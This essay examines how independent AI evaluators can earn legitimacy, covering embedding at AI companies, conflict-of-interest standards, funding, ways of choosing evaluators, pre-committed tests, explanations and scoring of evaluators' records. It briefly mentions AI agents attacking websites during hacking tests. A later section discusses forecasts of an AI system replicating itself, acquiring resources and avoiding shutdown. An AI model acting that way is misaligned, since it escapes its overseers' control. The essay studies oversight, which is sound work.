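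Feinstein, in *Legitimizing Agencies* (2024), tested this on US federal agencies. In a series of online experiments, 9,078 Americans, half Trump voters and half Biden voters, each read about one decision: the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) banning most loans with interest above 36% a year, the Department of Transportation limiting truckers to ten hours' work a day, or the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) letting power plants release 10% more pollution.

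Some participants read a neutral description of how agencies write rules. Others read that expert staff had written the rule, and that politicians could not fire them for disagreeing. A third group read that the agency had invited and answered public comments, and a fourth read that the president had called for the rule and the White House had approved it. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate. The table shows the average rating with the neutral description and how much each other version changed it.

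| Decision | Neutral description | Protected experts | Public comments | President's involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFPB, loan ban | 5.44 | +0.22 | +0.15 | −0.27 |
| Transportation, truckers' hours | 5.57 | +0.19 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| EPA, more pollution | 3.42 | +0.23 | +0.13 | +0.16 |

Protected experts raised legitimacy by a statistically significant amount for all three agencies, but none of the increases from public comments was significant. The effect of experts was small, about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average effect of the procedure in the Swedish experiments was about the same, although those experiments measured acceptance rather than legitimacy.

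Feinstein added the neutral description later, so the participants who read it answered in 2023, while the others answered in 2022. Events in between could explain part of the difference. A shorter description used with the others in 2022 gives larger effects for experts (0.24 to 0.35), so timing is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The experiment can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of protection against dismissal, because the same participants read about both. A side test suggests that protection may have mattered more. The text about experts raised people's belief that the agency had used its expertise by only 0.3 points, whereas the text about public comments raised belief in public participation by 3.3. Most people probably already assumed that agencies employ experts but didn't know that politicians couldn't fire them.

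### Do experts help with people who dislike the decision?

The EPA rule is the closest test of this because it was unpopular. Feinstein cites a poll in which 80% of Americans wanted stricter limits on power plants. Experts raised the rule's legitimacy by as much as they did for the two popular rules, though the true effect could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.45.

The average increase doesn't show which participants responded. If 30% of participants liked the EPA rule and the whole increase came from them, their average increase would have been almost 0.8 points, about four times the effect on the popular rules. It is more likely that some opponents also responded. Asking people's views on the policy before telling them who wrote it would show whether they did.

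Learning about the experts had no detectable effect on whether people *supported* the rules. If the same holds for AI, a blocked developer might be slightly more willing to recognize an independent evaluator's right to decide, while still thinking the verdict is wrong. But ratings of legitimacy and support shared about 69% of their variation, so many participants may have given nearly the same answer to both questions. The unpopular rule also scored about 2 points lower than the other two, a gap roughly ten times the effect of learning about the experts. The three rules differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of outcome favorability, but it suggests that independence can do little for a verdict most people hate.

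The president's involvement had no consistent effect, partly because people's reactions depended on which president it was. Among Trump voters, reading that Trump was involved raised perceived legitimacy by 0.55 for the trucking rule and 0.63 for the EPA rule, while Biden's involvement lowered it by 0.42 for the trucking rule. Among Biden voters, Trump's involvement lowered it by 0.38 for the loan ban. This is a reason to worry about the White House's growing role in the US testing center, even if nobody there changes a finding.

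### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026, AI agents attacked business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability. The heads of leading AI companies then committed to independent evaluations, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a story from the California news organization CalMatters. Two companies have since let evaluators work inside them, which is called *embedding*.

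Anthropic announced on October 15 that six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, now had much the same access as its own employees. The company can't veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each will examine an agreed set of topics and publish its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

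Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes METR's position sound more secure than it is, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas no law requires Anthropic to keep METR. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questioned whether Anthropic's approach would produce meaningful oversight.

Even a justified redaction can reduce trust in an evaluator, because readers can't tell whether the missing passage would have helped an attacker or embarrassed the company. A delayed report raises a similar doubt if the model goes on sale first. Evaluators could reduce both doubts by stating how much the company removed, why, and whether the missing material would change the conclusion.

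In September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations had proposed terms for these arrangements in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators. They want evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, to speak directly to its board, and to publish their findings and evidence. A company could redact material only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. The intellectual property exception could justify many redactions, because an account of how a safeguard failed usually reveals something about how it works.

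### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On October 9, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

The Associated Press reported that the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

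Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, employees who aren't sure what they may share will probably tell METR less. The forum's conditions include candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but they protect only the evaluators from retaliation. A written rule listing what employees may tell an embedded evaluator would protect both sides better.

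### What the AEF-1 standard requires

Conditions for embedding build on *AEF-1*, which the forum published earlier, in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance*, AEF-1 is a standard and checklist for independent evaluations, and Transluce founded and chairs the forum. Its adopters already include Transluce, METR and SecureBio. The people who wrote the rules are therefore among the first to be covered by them, which is common in young professions but gives skeptics an obvious reason to object.

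The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman reviewed the clauses on independence in December. The table lists those he criticizes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), along with the stricter rules he found in medicine and science.

| Clause | What it requires | What it misses | A stricter rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The developer has no organizational or financial control over the evaluator | Control by one of the developer's competitors | Heart-treatment panels bar members with ties to a competing product from voting on the recommendations it affects |
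| 2.4 | The evaluator clearly discloses relevant conflicts of interest | The checklist has no specific question about, for example, a sibling's shares | |
| 2.4(3) | The evaluator discloses any stake that a competitor owns in it | It requires disclosure but does not forbid the stake | The same rule for heart-treatment panels |
| 2.4(5) | The evaluator discloses whether its staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor | Recent jobs, past consulting and job offers | The journal PNAS asks about the previous 48 months |

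Some of these gaps have already mattered. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in November was discussing a job with the company. The checklist still listed "No" under simultaneous employment, which was accurate because the member was only discussing a job. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report that covered OpenAI, but its checklist did not mention the earlier job. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that nothing public shows Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

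His source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures. METR therefore disclosed more than the checklist required, presumably because the general duty in clause 2.4 covers any relevant conflict. Although a careful evaluator can follow AEF-1 and tell readers everything they need, a careless one can still answer every question truthfully and omit the most important fact. A few extra questions about the past four years and about current job talks would fix this.

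A ban would be harder to justify than disclosure. Many people who know how to test the largest models learned to do it at the companies that build them. If evaluators had to exclude anyone who had worked for a developer in the past four years, they might lose many of their best testers. The medical rule is a compromise, since a person with a conflict can contribute knowledge but can't vote on the verdict.

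### Donors, careers and the next invitation

Bak-Coleman's broader objection is to where evaluators get their money and staff. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, published five days earlier, he maps the funding and staff ties of the forum's twelve members. Many received money from donors connected to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to give money where it will do the most good and has spent heavily on AI safety. Some of those donors also invested in AI companies, and staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. The head of Guidelight, for example, once advised OpenAI and later ran the AI program at one of the charities.

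Bak-Coleman judges whether this matters by METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He asks readers to imagine an environmental evaluator funded by a charity that is itself funded by investors in oil companies, an arrangement that would make most people suspicious.

The comparison is weaker than it seems because the donors' interests in AI conflict. An investor in an AI company gains from a "safe" verdict, but many of these donors also believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which may lead them to prefer an evaluator that finds danger. Campaigners could therefore cite a grant as evidence that METR favors the industry, while a developer could cite the same grant as evidence that METR is alarmist. The reasonable outsider in METR's test would have to be neutral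 between them, and neutral people rarely have a strong reason to read the disclosures.

None of these connections shows that an evaluator has changed a finding, and Bak-Coleman says his concern is the structure and how legitimate it appears, not anyone's intentions. He isn't neutral about the subject, since he dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims", but his evidence on funding deserves attention because readers can check it. People involved with the forum responded to his first article by pointing him to AEF-1, which contains little about donors. According to his second article, AEF-1 allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, also reported close ties between a United Nations panel on AI and donors who had financed the companies it assessed.

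An evaluator's hope of being invited back is the hardest conflict of interest to disclose. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who works on audit bills, told CalMatters that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with this pressure. Disclosure would do little, since every evaluator who works by invitation would have to disclose the same thing.

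A law could give evaluators access without the provider's invitation. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that draft EU rules would give evaluators working under the AI Act access to a model's internal parameters and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. An evaluator working for the Commission on those terms could publish a harsh report and still return the next year.

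### Who should pay

Money creates a similar pressure, and its size is easy to estimate:

*Expected cost of an unwelcome verdict = fall in the chance of renewal × value of the future work*

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $500,000 a year, and renewing the contract would bring four more years of work, worth $2 million. If an "unsafe" verdict cuts the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%, publishing it costs the evaluator an average of $800,000 (0.4 × $2 million). These invented figures show why it isn't enough to ban payments that depend on the findings, as the forum's conditions do. This contract would comply with the ban, because the evaluator receives the same fee this year whatever it finds.

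Donations avoid that problem, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropy too unpredictable to support a large system of evaluators. It proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would convene the founding members and provide the initial money.

Paying evaluators from a common fund would help if no single developer could cut off an evaluator that had embarrassed it, but it would not help with a finding that embarrassed the whole industry, such as a flaw in a safeguard that every company uses. The fund's usefulness also depends on who controls it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes its members as using outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with them. Campaigners would have more reason to trust a fund that collected a fixed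 fee from every large developer and had no developers on its board.

### Audit laws

Illinois's audit law lets the developer choose its auditor. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law in September that creates a registry of AI evaluators, in addition to the voluntary framework for verification organizations. He also appointed a group of experts to recommend, by November, whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the companies with the most powerful systems and define an adequate audit.

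A registry lets the public see who does this work, and the state could later assign auditors from it. But as long as companies can choose freely from the registry, it does not reduce the pressure Bauer-Kahan described. According to the CalMatters story, the Carnegie Endowment found in the spring that about three in four Californians want the government to require tests of advanced models, so a stronger law might be popular at first.

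Requiring an audit achieves little if the law defines the audit badly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change how employers behave.

### Four ways to choose an evaluator

A law or voluntary scheme can let the developer choose the evaluator, draw one at random from an accredited pool, have a central body choose, or divide the choice between opposing sides, and each method gives someone grounds for complaint.

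| Method | Who could still claim bias | How it can get stuck |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses | Campaigners, rivals and foreign governments | No credible evaluator accepts the developer's terms |
| Random draw from an accredited pool | Anyone who distrusts whoever accredits the pool | Conflict-of-interest rules exclude nearly everyone |
| Central clearinghouse | The party out of power, or a developer at odds with the government | Its leadership is vacant, or developers opt out |
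| Opposed sides choose | Groups that belong to neither side | The panel splits evenly |

### Letting the developer choose, or drawing at random

The best evidence on these methods comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

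Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. Because the researchers changed several things together, random assignment may explain only part of the improvement. The rechecks may have mattered as much, and they are harder to copy in AI, where two honest teams can disagree about how dangerous a model is. The experiment shows that auditors became more trustworthy, but it doesn't show that factory owners or neighbors trusted them more.

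A random draw stops the developer from picking a friendly evaluator, but it can't produce an acceptable one if one side distrusts the whole pool. Even partial distrust is a problem. If campaigners distrust four of ten accredited evaluators because of their ties to industry, and the developer distrusts three others because of their donors, a random draw produces an evaluator acceptable to both sides only three times in ten. If each side could first strike the names it distrusts, the draw would always pick one of the remaining three, but there would be no one left to draw if the two sides' objections covered all ten.

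Whoever controls accreditation would come under similar pressure. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so strict accreditation could help it against new competitors. Rules that only large firms can afford to follow would also shrink the pool of evaluators and make the draw less random in practice.

### A central clearinghouse

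The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers. An opt-in fee on the industry would pay for the audits and help new auditing firms enter the market. The proposal borrows from financial auditing, in which an independent board under government oversight supervises the firms that check public companies' accounts. It goes further by assigning the auditors, whereas public companies still choose their own.

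A central body can match the evaluator to the risk, for example by assigning a team with biologists to examine whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. It could also rotate evaluators, which a purely random draw wouldn't guarantee. Developers who stayed in the scheme would lose the power to punish an evaluator.

Opt-in participation weakens that protection. A developer that expected a bad verdict could refuse to join, or could leave after receiving one, and a clearinghouse that relied on that developer's fee would have some reason to keep it happy. A mandatory fee would solve this but would probably be much harder to get through Congress.

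The other weakness is political. The federation wants private auditors to do the testing partly because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. But the clearinghouse would still decide which auditors qualify. If a president could influence that decision, opponents would suspect every approved auditor, and Feinstein's results suggest that their reaction would depend on who was president. Publishing fixed accreditation criteria and a record of every assignment would make favoritism easier to detect but wouldn't prevent it.

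### Letting opposed sides choose

In many international disputes between investors and governments, each side appoints one arbitrator and a third person chairs the panel, so each side has an arbitrator who it believes will take its case seriously. Van den Berg (2010), in *Dissenting Opinions by Party-Appointed Arbitrators in Investment Arbitration*, looked at about 150 decisions and found 34 with dissenting opinions, nearly all by arbitrators the losing side had appointed.

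Critics see this as evidence that appointed arbitrators favor the side that chose them, and it probably is. But in more than three-quarters of the decisions, nobody dissented, not even the loser's own appointee. Similar agreement could help with AI, because a developer loses its easiest objection when an evaluator it chose finds its system unsafe. However, Van den Berg's figures don't show whether losers found these awards easier to accept.

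Employers and unions in the United States use a simpler method to choose arbitrators for some labor disputes. A federal agency sends them a list of seven arbitrators, and they take turns striking names until one remains, so the process always selects someone. But an arbitrator who wants more work has to avoid annoying either side, and one way to do that is to rule for each side about half the time. This would be a serious fault in an AI evaluator, because the share of models that are dangerous may not be half.

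An election board with equal numbers from each party and no neutral member represents both parties but lets either one block a decision. In August 2022, Michigan's state board, which has two Republicans and two Democrats, split evenly over whether to put an abortion-rights measure on the ballot. The state's supreme court had to order the board to include it.

Balanced selection is harder for AI because there are more than two sides. The developer could name one evaluator, but campaigners, rivals, customers and foreign governments all have some claim to name another, and none of them can speak for the rest. Rivals would be a particularly poor choice, since they gain if the model stays off the market. Most of the public has no settled side and would have no representative unless the chair acted as one.

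Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that having equal numbers of evaluators on each side matters less than finding independent thinkers with public reputations to protect. Forum AI is describing its own experts, so the argument is partly advertising. A reputation can protect independence if the expert's peers punish bad work, but an expert known mainly as a prominent critic or defender of AI may damage that reputation by reaching conclusions their supporters don't expect.

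Any panel that can split evenly also needs a rule for ties. If a model can go on sale unless a majority calls it unsafe, the developer needs to persuade only half the panel. The campaigners have the same advantage if release requires a majority to call it safe. Adding a neutral chair prevents most ties, but the sides will then disagree about who the chair should be, so they would do better to agree on how to appoint one before anybody knows which model will be evaluated first.

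## Fixing tests in advance, giving reasons and being judged by events

Setting rules early helps for the test itself as well as for the people who run it. If a developer and its critics agree on how an evaluator will test a model and what counts as a failure before either knows the result, neither can pick rules that favor its own side. The losing side will also find it harder to attack a test it accepted.

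### Committing before the result is known

Suppose an evaluator is testing whether a model helps beginners make a pathogen, and must decide how many attempts each beginner gets. After the results, a developer whose model helped a beginner succeed on the ninth attempt will say that five attempts were enough, and campaigners will say that a real attacker would have kept going. Before the test, neither side knows which number would help it, so both have some reason to prefer the one that gives the most accurate answer. The developer could be blamed for an accident if a lax test cleared a dangerous model. Campaigners need the test to stay influential, and it would soon lose influence if it failed harmless models.

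A prior agreement also leaves less room for motivated reasoning. In Kunda's account, people who want to believe a conclusion need an argument for it that might convince a neutral observer, and a neutral observer will ask why the developer didn't object to the test sooner. The developer can still say that the evaluator ran the test badly, but that complaint is narrower and easier to check.

Fixing tests in advance works only if both sides are really uncertain about the results. A developer has usually tested its own model and can guess how it will do, and some campaigners would like to stop almost any frontier model. Both sides know less about future models, particularly those of other companies, so an agreement covering every developer for the next three years should be fairer than one negotiated over a finished product. In the dispute over Fable, the government had not published a threshold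 for a shutdown, so the two sides had to argue about what counted as a serious weakness as well as whether Fable had one.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design a test together and write down in advance what each result would mean. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe one from April and May 2023 about whether AI will cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. It had five steps:

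1. **Recruit both sides.** Eleven "skeptics" had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The organizers expected the eleven "concerned" participants to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the skeptics were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records at predicting events a year or two ahead.
2. **Learn the other side's case.** Participants argued on a forum and had a call with an opponent every two weeks, in which each had to summarize the other's views.
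3. **Look for cruxes.** A *crux* here is an event, usually by 2030, that would change people's minds. The group came up with about 250 ideas, and the organizers turned 33 of them into quick forecasting questions and four into longer ones.
4. **Write down the consequences.** For each crux, participants estimated how likely it was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.
5. **Wait for the results.**

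The fourth step is the commitment, and simple arithmetic makes it stricter than it looks. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and who thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that event would raise her estimate to 28%, its absence has to lower her estimate to 15.7%, because the two possibilities must average out at her present view:

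*0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%*

Someone who fixes a test in advance can't treat one result as proof and dismiss the other. A developer and a campaigner could fill in the same numbers before an evaluator published its verdict.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether an evaluator such as METR would find by 2030 that an AI system could replicate on its own, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Both the skeptics and the concerned participants thought the answer should matter. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning it would, on average, narrow the gap between typical members of the two groups only from 22.7 points to 21.5.

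Most of the questions resolve in 2030, so events haven't yet shown which side was right, but two months of argument changed few minds. The skeptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because of how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk, not because of their opponents' arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because each side could summarize the other's case fairly well.

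The two groups started from different views of the world. Skeptics expected it to change slowly, as it usually has, while the concerned participants thought of what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. One test result does little to change either view, and the two sides may not even interpret it the same way. If a test finds that an AI "avoided shutdown", someone who thinks AI is harmless will expect a technicality, while someone who fears AI will imagine a system resisting a government.

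Each group also said it would learn a lot from seeing its own experts change their minds. For the skeptics these experts were superforecasters, and for the concerned they were respected safety researchers. The groups had only 22 people in total, and the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, helped find the concerned ones. Still, the finding suggests that an evaluator could better persuade a faction by convincing a few people the faction already respects than by publishing a longer report.

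### A test that both sides failed

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a completed neuroscience collaboration that compared two accounts of how the brain produces experience. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a network's ability to influence itself, probably toward the back of the brain. Workspace theory ties it to information being broadcast across the brain, especially through the prefrontal cortex at the front. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions, pass and fail criteria, and what each result would mean. Neutral teams then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images.

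Both theories made some correct predictions, but important ones failed. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image disappeared, which the researchers mostly didn't find. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchronization within the back of the brain, which they didn't find.

Neither side gave up its theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that the researchers declined to name a winner, and that supporters of workspace theory published their own reading of the same data. They had some justification. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* argues that the predictions were peripheral, because they concerned activity in particular brain areas rather than the core of either theory. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a different adversarial collaboration, explains that when researchers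 look for a test on which every theory makes a prediction, they can end up with a compromise that misses what matters most to each theory.

A developer could likewise accept that its model failed the pathogen test but deny that the failure makes the model dangerous in real use. An advance agreement therefore has to settle the consequence of failing as well as the score, for instance that a failed model stays off the market until it passes.

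Scientists who have taken part in adversarial collaborations describe modest changes of mind. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) heard from 29 scholars in 13 projects. About a third reported that beliefs had changed, about a quarter reported that they hadn't, and the rest gave more complicated answers. One said that people don't much change their minds: "They just open them a little wider." Most thought that collaborating had improved the research, and they had few serious conflicts. These collaborations probably went better than most, since nobody who had abandoned one replied. The scientists also had less at stake than a developer would, because a scientist whose theory fails a test keeps her job and can publish the result.

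### When a threshold moves

Several leading AI developers have already made a kind of advance commitment. Their safety frameworks set *capability thresholds*, such as the ability to help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. In principle, this works as a prior agreement should, because the company sets the threshold before it knows which model will reach it. But the company also judges whether a model has reached the threshold, and can change it.

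In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised stronger protection against theft for models that might cross the weapons threshold. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed that promise to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, roughly employees who have, or can request, lasting access to the systems that handle the model. The capability threshold did not change, but the company now had to do less when a model crossed it. Eight days after the change, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the stronger protections.

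OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to hold a model back whenever it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards. It argued in part that stopping alone would leave less careful developers in the lead.

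These changes may have been sensible. Companies wrote the first thresholds before anyone knew much about testing for them, and a rule against all revision would preserve the mistakes. It is also very hard to stop a determined employee with full access from stealing a model. But when a company loosens a requirement days before a model has to meet it, outsiders can't tell whether the company is correcting a mistake or making things easier for itself, and anyone who already doubted its honesty has good reason to doubt it more.

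It would help to apply a looser requirement only to models whose training begins after the change. A company that can't wait could publish the current model's results under both the old requirement and the new one. Governments would need a similar rule for tightening requirements, since a developer would be just as suspicious of a threshold that became stricter the week before its launch.

### What reasons do for the losing side

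Even a verdict that follows from a fixed threshold needs an explanation, and older research suggests that a good one helps. *To justify or excuse?* (2003) combined 54 samples and found that explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was and whether they cooperated, retaliated or withdrew. The benefit was larger after unfavorable outcomes, when an evaluator needs it.

Excuses, which point to something outside the decision-maker's control, worked better than justifications, which accept responsibility and defend the decision as right. An evaluator offers an excuse when it says "the law sets the limit and your model exceeded it", and a justification when it says "we blocked your model to protect the public". A threshold that somebody else fixed in advance gives the evaluator an honest excuse, which it lacks if it invents its standard as it goes along.

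However, the meta-analysis covered both whether people received an explanation and how adequate they found it. People may rate an explanation as inadequate just because they dislike the decision. Experiments that assign the explanation at random avoid this problem, and two recent ones are much less encouraging.

In *Does Procedural Fairness Impact Public Perception of Judicial Opinions?*, Robinson and Evans (2025) showed 861 Americans a video of a police chase in which an officer ran a driver off the road. Participants then read a news story in which the Supreme Court ruled for the police or for the driver. In one version, the Court called the case difficult and said the losing side had made a good point. In the other, it said the answer was obvious and anyone would see the facts the same way. Liking the decision raised perceived fairness by about 20%, and fair reasoning raised it by about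 5%. In a second experiment, which involved a protest at an abortion clinic and had 1,785 participants, agreement with the decision mattered about ten times as much as the reasoning.

Fair reasoning had no measurable effect on the legitimacy of the courts. Some participants may have missed it, because those in the first experiment answered only about two-thirds of the questions about the Court's reasoning correctly. In that experiment, fair reasoning seemed to increase legitimacy among very liberal participants who disliked the ruling, but the second experiment didn't replicate this, so it may have been chance.

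Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, tested transparency on 929 people in Germany. Participants believed that an AI system was dividing up jobs, working hours, garden plots and kindergarten places among them and 40 others. Each person got the option they wanted in two of the four cases. Some were given no explanation of how the system decided, some a short list of the factors it weighed, and some a technical account with a neural network diagram.

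Getting the preferred option greatly increased perceived fairness, trust, acceptance and willingness to use the system. Transparency had no effect on these, even for people who didn't get the option they preferred. To test whether an effect was absent, and not merely too small to detect, Esch and colleagues used a *Bayes factor*, which compares how well the data fit a model with the effect and a model without it. The Bayes factor was 0.013 for the idea that transparency changes how much the result affects acceptance, so the data favored "no such effect" by about 77 to 1. That ratio probably overstates the evidence, because the researchers kept their software's default settings, which allow for very large effects and so tend to favor the model without the effect.

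The old and new findings can both be right. In the German experiment, the explanation came before the outcome and described how the system worked in general, so it didn't tell the losers why they had lost. The judicial opinions did respond to the losing side, but the readers were onlookers with views about police or abortion, and the rulings were not about them. *To justify or excuse?* found larger benefits from explanations when people had something practical, personal or moral at stake. An evaluator may therefore gain more by telling the developer exactly what failed than by publishing a general report on its methods. The report is still worth publishing because it lets competent outsiders find mistakes.

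### Judging a decision by what happened next

Later events will change people's opinion of a verdict, whatever they thought of it at first. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 how strongly outcomes affect judgments of a decision, even when the person judging knows everything the decision-maker knew. In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions, some of which differed only in outcome.

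One case was about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Someone decides to go ahead. Even if the figure of 70 applies only to those who survive the operation, the patient can expect 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years with surgery and 10 without it, so the decision looks reasonable before the outcome is known. The students still rated it higher when told that the operation had succeeded than when told that it had failed.

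Twenty students is a very small sample, and each saw both versions, so some remembered their first rating and repeated it. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people who each saw only one version. The difference was larger, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations depending on whether the patient or the physician had decided. At 1.1, the average person who read about a success rated the decision higher than about 86% of those who read about a failure. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, lists this as the only replication on record and counts it as successful.

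Aiyer and colleagues also asked participants whether people should take the outcome into account. Those who said they shouldn't still rated the successful decision 0.64 standard deviations higher. The estimate is imprecise (plausible range 0.21 to 1.08), but it suggests that telling people about outcome bias won't eliminate it.

In the surgery case, the reader knows the risk was 8%, so the patient's death is not evidence about whether the decision was sound. Outsiders rarely know how risky a model looked to the evaluator that cleared it, so an accident is some evidence that the evaluator missed something. The bias is treating one accident as much stronger evidence than it is. An evaluator can limit this by publishing its risk estimate with its verdict. "Safe, with about a 2% chance of a serious incident in the first year" will still sound bad after an incident, but a fair-minded critic can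 compare the outcome with the estimate.

### The accident that never happened

Accidents expose mistaken clearances, but nothing similar exposes mistaken refusals.

| Verdict | If the model is dangerous | If the model is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared | Possibly an accident that everyone can see | Nothing happens |
| Blocked | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |

Three of the four cases look the same from outside. The year-2000 computer problem shows how people interpret such cases. Many older programs stored the year as two digits and could read 2000 as 1900. By common estimates, governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars finding and repairing them. There were few serious failures on January 1, 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or there was never much danger.

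Skeptics pointed to countries such as Italy and Russia, which had spent much less and also had little trouble. Defenders of the repairs replied that those countries depended less on computers and had benefited from software that others had already fixed. Neither side changed its mind, because both could explain the quiet night.

Tests and actual failures were better evidence about the millennium bug than the quiet night was. Engineers had set the clocks forward on test machines and watched programs fail. A few faults also got through, including one at a hospital in Sheffield, England, where a computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. These cases proved that the fault was real, but we can't tell from them how much damage it would have done if nobody had acted.

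An evaluator that blocks a model can collect similar evidence. It can keep the model in a secure setting and demonstrate the failure to experts whom the developer trusts. It can also watch what happens when another company releases a comparable model, but that evidence is weaker than it seems. If such a model has a 10% chance of causing serious harm in a year, there is a 90% chance that it will cause no serious harm that year, and the developer of the blocked model will then call this proof that the evaluator was wrong.

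Evaluators face pressure to be both cautious and lenient. The public will blame them for accidents, while developers will complain about every refusal because it immediately loses them sales. After several years without accidents, a legislator could also reasonably ask why the country still pays for a testing center, a question that may be harder to answer the better the center has done its work.

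### Scoring a record

A long record of verdicts is easier to judge if the evaluator states probabilities. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, where *p* is the probability the evaluator gave to an event and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

*Score = (p − o)²*

A lower score is better. Suppose two evaluators estimate the chance that outsiders will break a model's safeguards within three months of release. The true chance is 30% for every model. The careful evaluator says 30% each time, and the careless one says 5%.

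| | Careful (30%) | Careless (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score when the safeguards hold | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
| Score when someone breaks them | 0.49 | 0.9025 |
| Average over 100 models, 30 of them broken | 0.21 | 0.2725 |

On any single model, the careless evaluator has a 70% chance of getting the better score, because the safeguards will probably hold. Its chance of being ahead falls to about 15% after 10 models and about 2% after 50. A faction that judges evaluators on their latest verdict will therefore often prefer the worse one, while a public record of 50 verdicts would nearly always identify the better one. The record can include only released models, since nobody finds out what the blocked ones would have done.

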